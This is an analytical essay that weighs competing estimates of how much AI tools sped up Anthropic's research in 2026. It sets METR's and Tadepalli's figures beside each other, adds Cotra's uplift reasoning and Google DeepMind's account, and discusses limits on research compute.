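All of this concerns what a company in Anthropic's position should have done. Tadepalli has no figures showing that Anthropic's research compute grew faster than before. Research compute was already growing quickly, so only growth above the old trend could have contributed to an acceleration.

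### What is held fixed

If Tadepalli is right about the chips, and Anthropic added them only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then METR's 80% and his 44% can both be correct, because they measure different things.

If Anthropic lost its AI tools but kept the extra chips, its software progress would slow by a factor of 1.62. This is AI's direct effect, and it accounts for 44% of the acceleration on a log scale. If the tools had never existed, Anthropic would not have added the chips either, and progress would be slower by a factor of 2.41. This total effect accounts for 80% of the acceleration. Barlark reports that Tadepalli considers this a charitable reading of METR's figure.

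The table uses the same example and the equal weights for training compute and software:

| Situation | Pace of software progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools and extra research chips | 3.0x | 2.0x |
| Extra chips, no AI tools | 1.8x | 1.4x |
| AI tools, no extra chips | 2.0x | 1.5x |
| Neither | 1.2x | 1.1x |

Anthropic's reason for adding the chips affects only AI's total contribution, not its direct contribution of 44%. If Anthropic expanded research because its revenue was soaring, and would have done so without AI tools, the total contribution is also 44%. If AI uplift was the reason for half of the expansion, measured in logarithms, the total contribution is 44% plus half of the expansion's 36% share, or 62%.

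A forecaster estimating how much faster Anthropic is moving because AI exists needs the total effect, while a government considering a limit on research compute needs the row with AI tools and no extra chips. In this example, preventing the compute expansion would have removed about half of the overall acceleration, regardless of how the credit is divided. Tadepalli concludes that his analysis favours rules that restrict research compute. His case would be weaker if Anthropic had added few chips, although a strict enough limit would still slow research.

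If METR's 80% includes chips that Anthropic added because of AI uplift, a forecaster who multiplies it by a separate term for faster growth in research compute counts those chips twice.

### Cotra's reading

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she asks how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled overall progress. Training compute supplies part of that progress, so software progress must have sped up by more than a factor of two, and she uses a range of two to three.

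She then gives labour and experiment compute equal weight. If AI raises only the labour term, the uplift must be the square of the speed-up in software progress, or 4x to 9x. Ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, so the uplift must keep growing to maintain the faster pace. She estimates, with great uncertainty, that the uplift is now about 10x.

This calculation assumes that research compute has not grown faster than its old trend. If compute had expanded in step with uplift, as in Tadepalli's model, the initial uplift would only need to equal the software speed-up of 2x to 3x. Knowing the true uplift would therefore provide evidence about how fast research compute had grown.

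Cotra notes that informal reports from Anthropic's staff put uplift at about 12x, close to her estimate. If that were accurate and compute had grown in proportion, software progress would have become about 12 times as fast, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, and overall progress 6.5 times as fast. METR found no speedup close to that size. The reports therefore fit Cotra's assumption better than Tadepalli's, but they are weak evidence because people judge their own uplift poorly.

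Both readings support worry about further acceleration, but they imply different limits on it. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. On her assumptions, AI has produced the current speed-up while research compute has stayed on its old trend. If Tadepalli is right, each further speed-up needs another expansion of research compute, and chip factories and electricity supplies may not be able to grow quickly enough to support it.

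The division of credit also affects whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Cotra, the threshold requires progress that is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automation rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Someone who counts the extra research chips as a separate input could accept METR's measurement and still disagree.

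Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current ones.

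### Google DeepMind's different account

If AI tools were enough to double the pace of progress, other leading developers with similar tools should have sped up too. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026).

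Koray Kavukcuoglu, a top Google DeepMind executive, gave a different impression a few weeks later when he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. The News International covered the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements can be true, because AI can be a major cause of progress without the pace increasing. Suppose that harder ideas would have slowed software progress by a third, but AI help made it 1.5 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The pace would stay the same, since ⅔ × 1.5 = 1, even though AI was responsible for a third of current progress. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind.

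Google DeepMind's steady index is evidence against the idea that a company can double its pace just by writing most of its code with AI. It is weaker evidence against METR's finding about Anthropic, because the companies use different indices and may use AI differently in research. It does not clearly favour Tadepalli either. Google DeepMind credited compute for one model's unusually high score, but Decrypt's summary does not separate research compute from training compute.

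### The figures that would decide it

The most useful evidence would be a monthly record of the computing power Anthropic used, starting well before October 2025. It would have to give amounts as well as percentages, and list final training runs, experiments, AI research agents and customer use separately.

Suppose Anthropic's research compute had been growing 3.7x a year, the rate that Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI's. The next table shows what different growth rates in the year to October 2026 would imply. It uses the same threefold speed-up in software, Tadepalli's exponents and the 20% for other causes, and leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

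| Growth of research compute in the year | AI's direct share | Compute's share | AI uplift required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7x (old trend) | 80% | 0% | 4.9x |
| 5.6x | 63% | 17% | 3.5x |
| 7.4x | 52% | 28% | 2.8x |
| 8.9x (in step with uplift) | 44% | 36% | 2.4x |

Purchase records would help in estimating AI's total effect. If Anthropic ordered chips before its AI tools became useful, the order can't have been a response to the uplift from those tools, although the company could still have moved the chips into research afterwards. Internal planning documents might show whether managers moved chips because researchers had more experiments to run or because higher revenue had increased the whole budget.

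Anthropic published a little of this information in its September measurements of the pace of AI development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute during 13–20 July, and AI-driven research and development used about 12%.

These shares cover a single week, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate. The 12% does give a rough upper limit on how much AI-driven research could have added to research compute. Even if AI-driven research had used no compute a year earlier and everything else had stayed on trend, adding it would have raised research compute by a factor of only 1/0.88, or about 1.14. For research compute to have grown in step with an uplift of 2.4x, Anthropic must also have expanded other research well beyond its old trend.

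METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR reached a conclusion. The company says it will let independent evaluators from several organisations monitor metrics of this kind.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, offers a more detailed proposal, in which AI companies would log every computing job and regularly publish independently audited totals. In its made-up example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and development and 19% for serving customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting the capabilities share to 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

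Their capabilities category combines experiments, data generation, training more capable models and the AI agents that support this work. That suits a limit on overall development, but it would not settle the dispute between METR and Tadepalli. A company could double its experiments and shorten its training runs without changing the published total. The underlying logs would be detailed enough to separate experiments from training runs.
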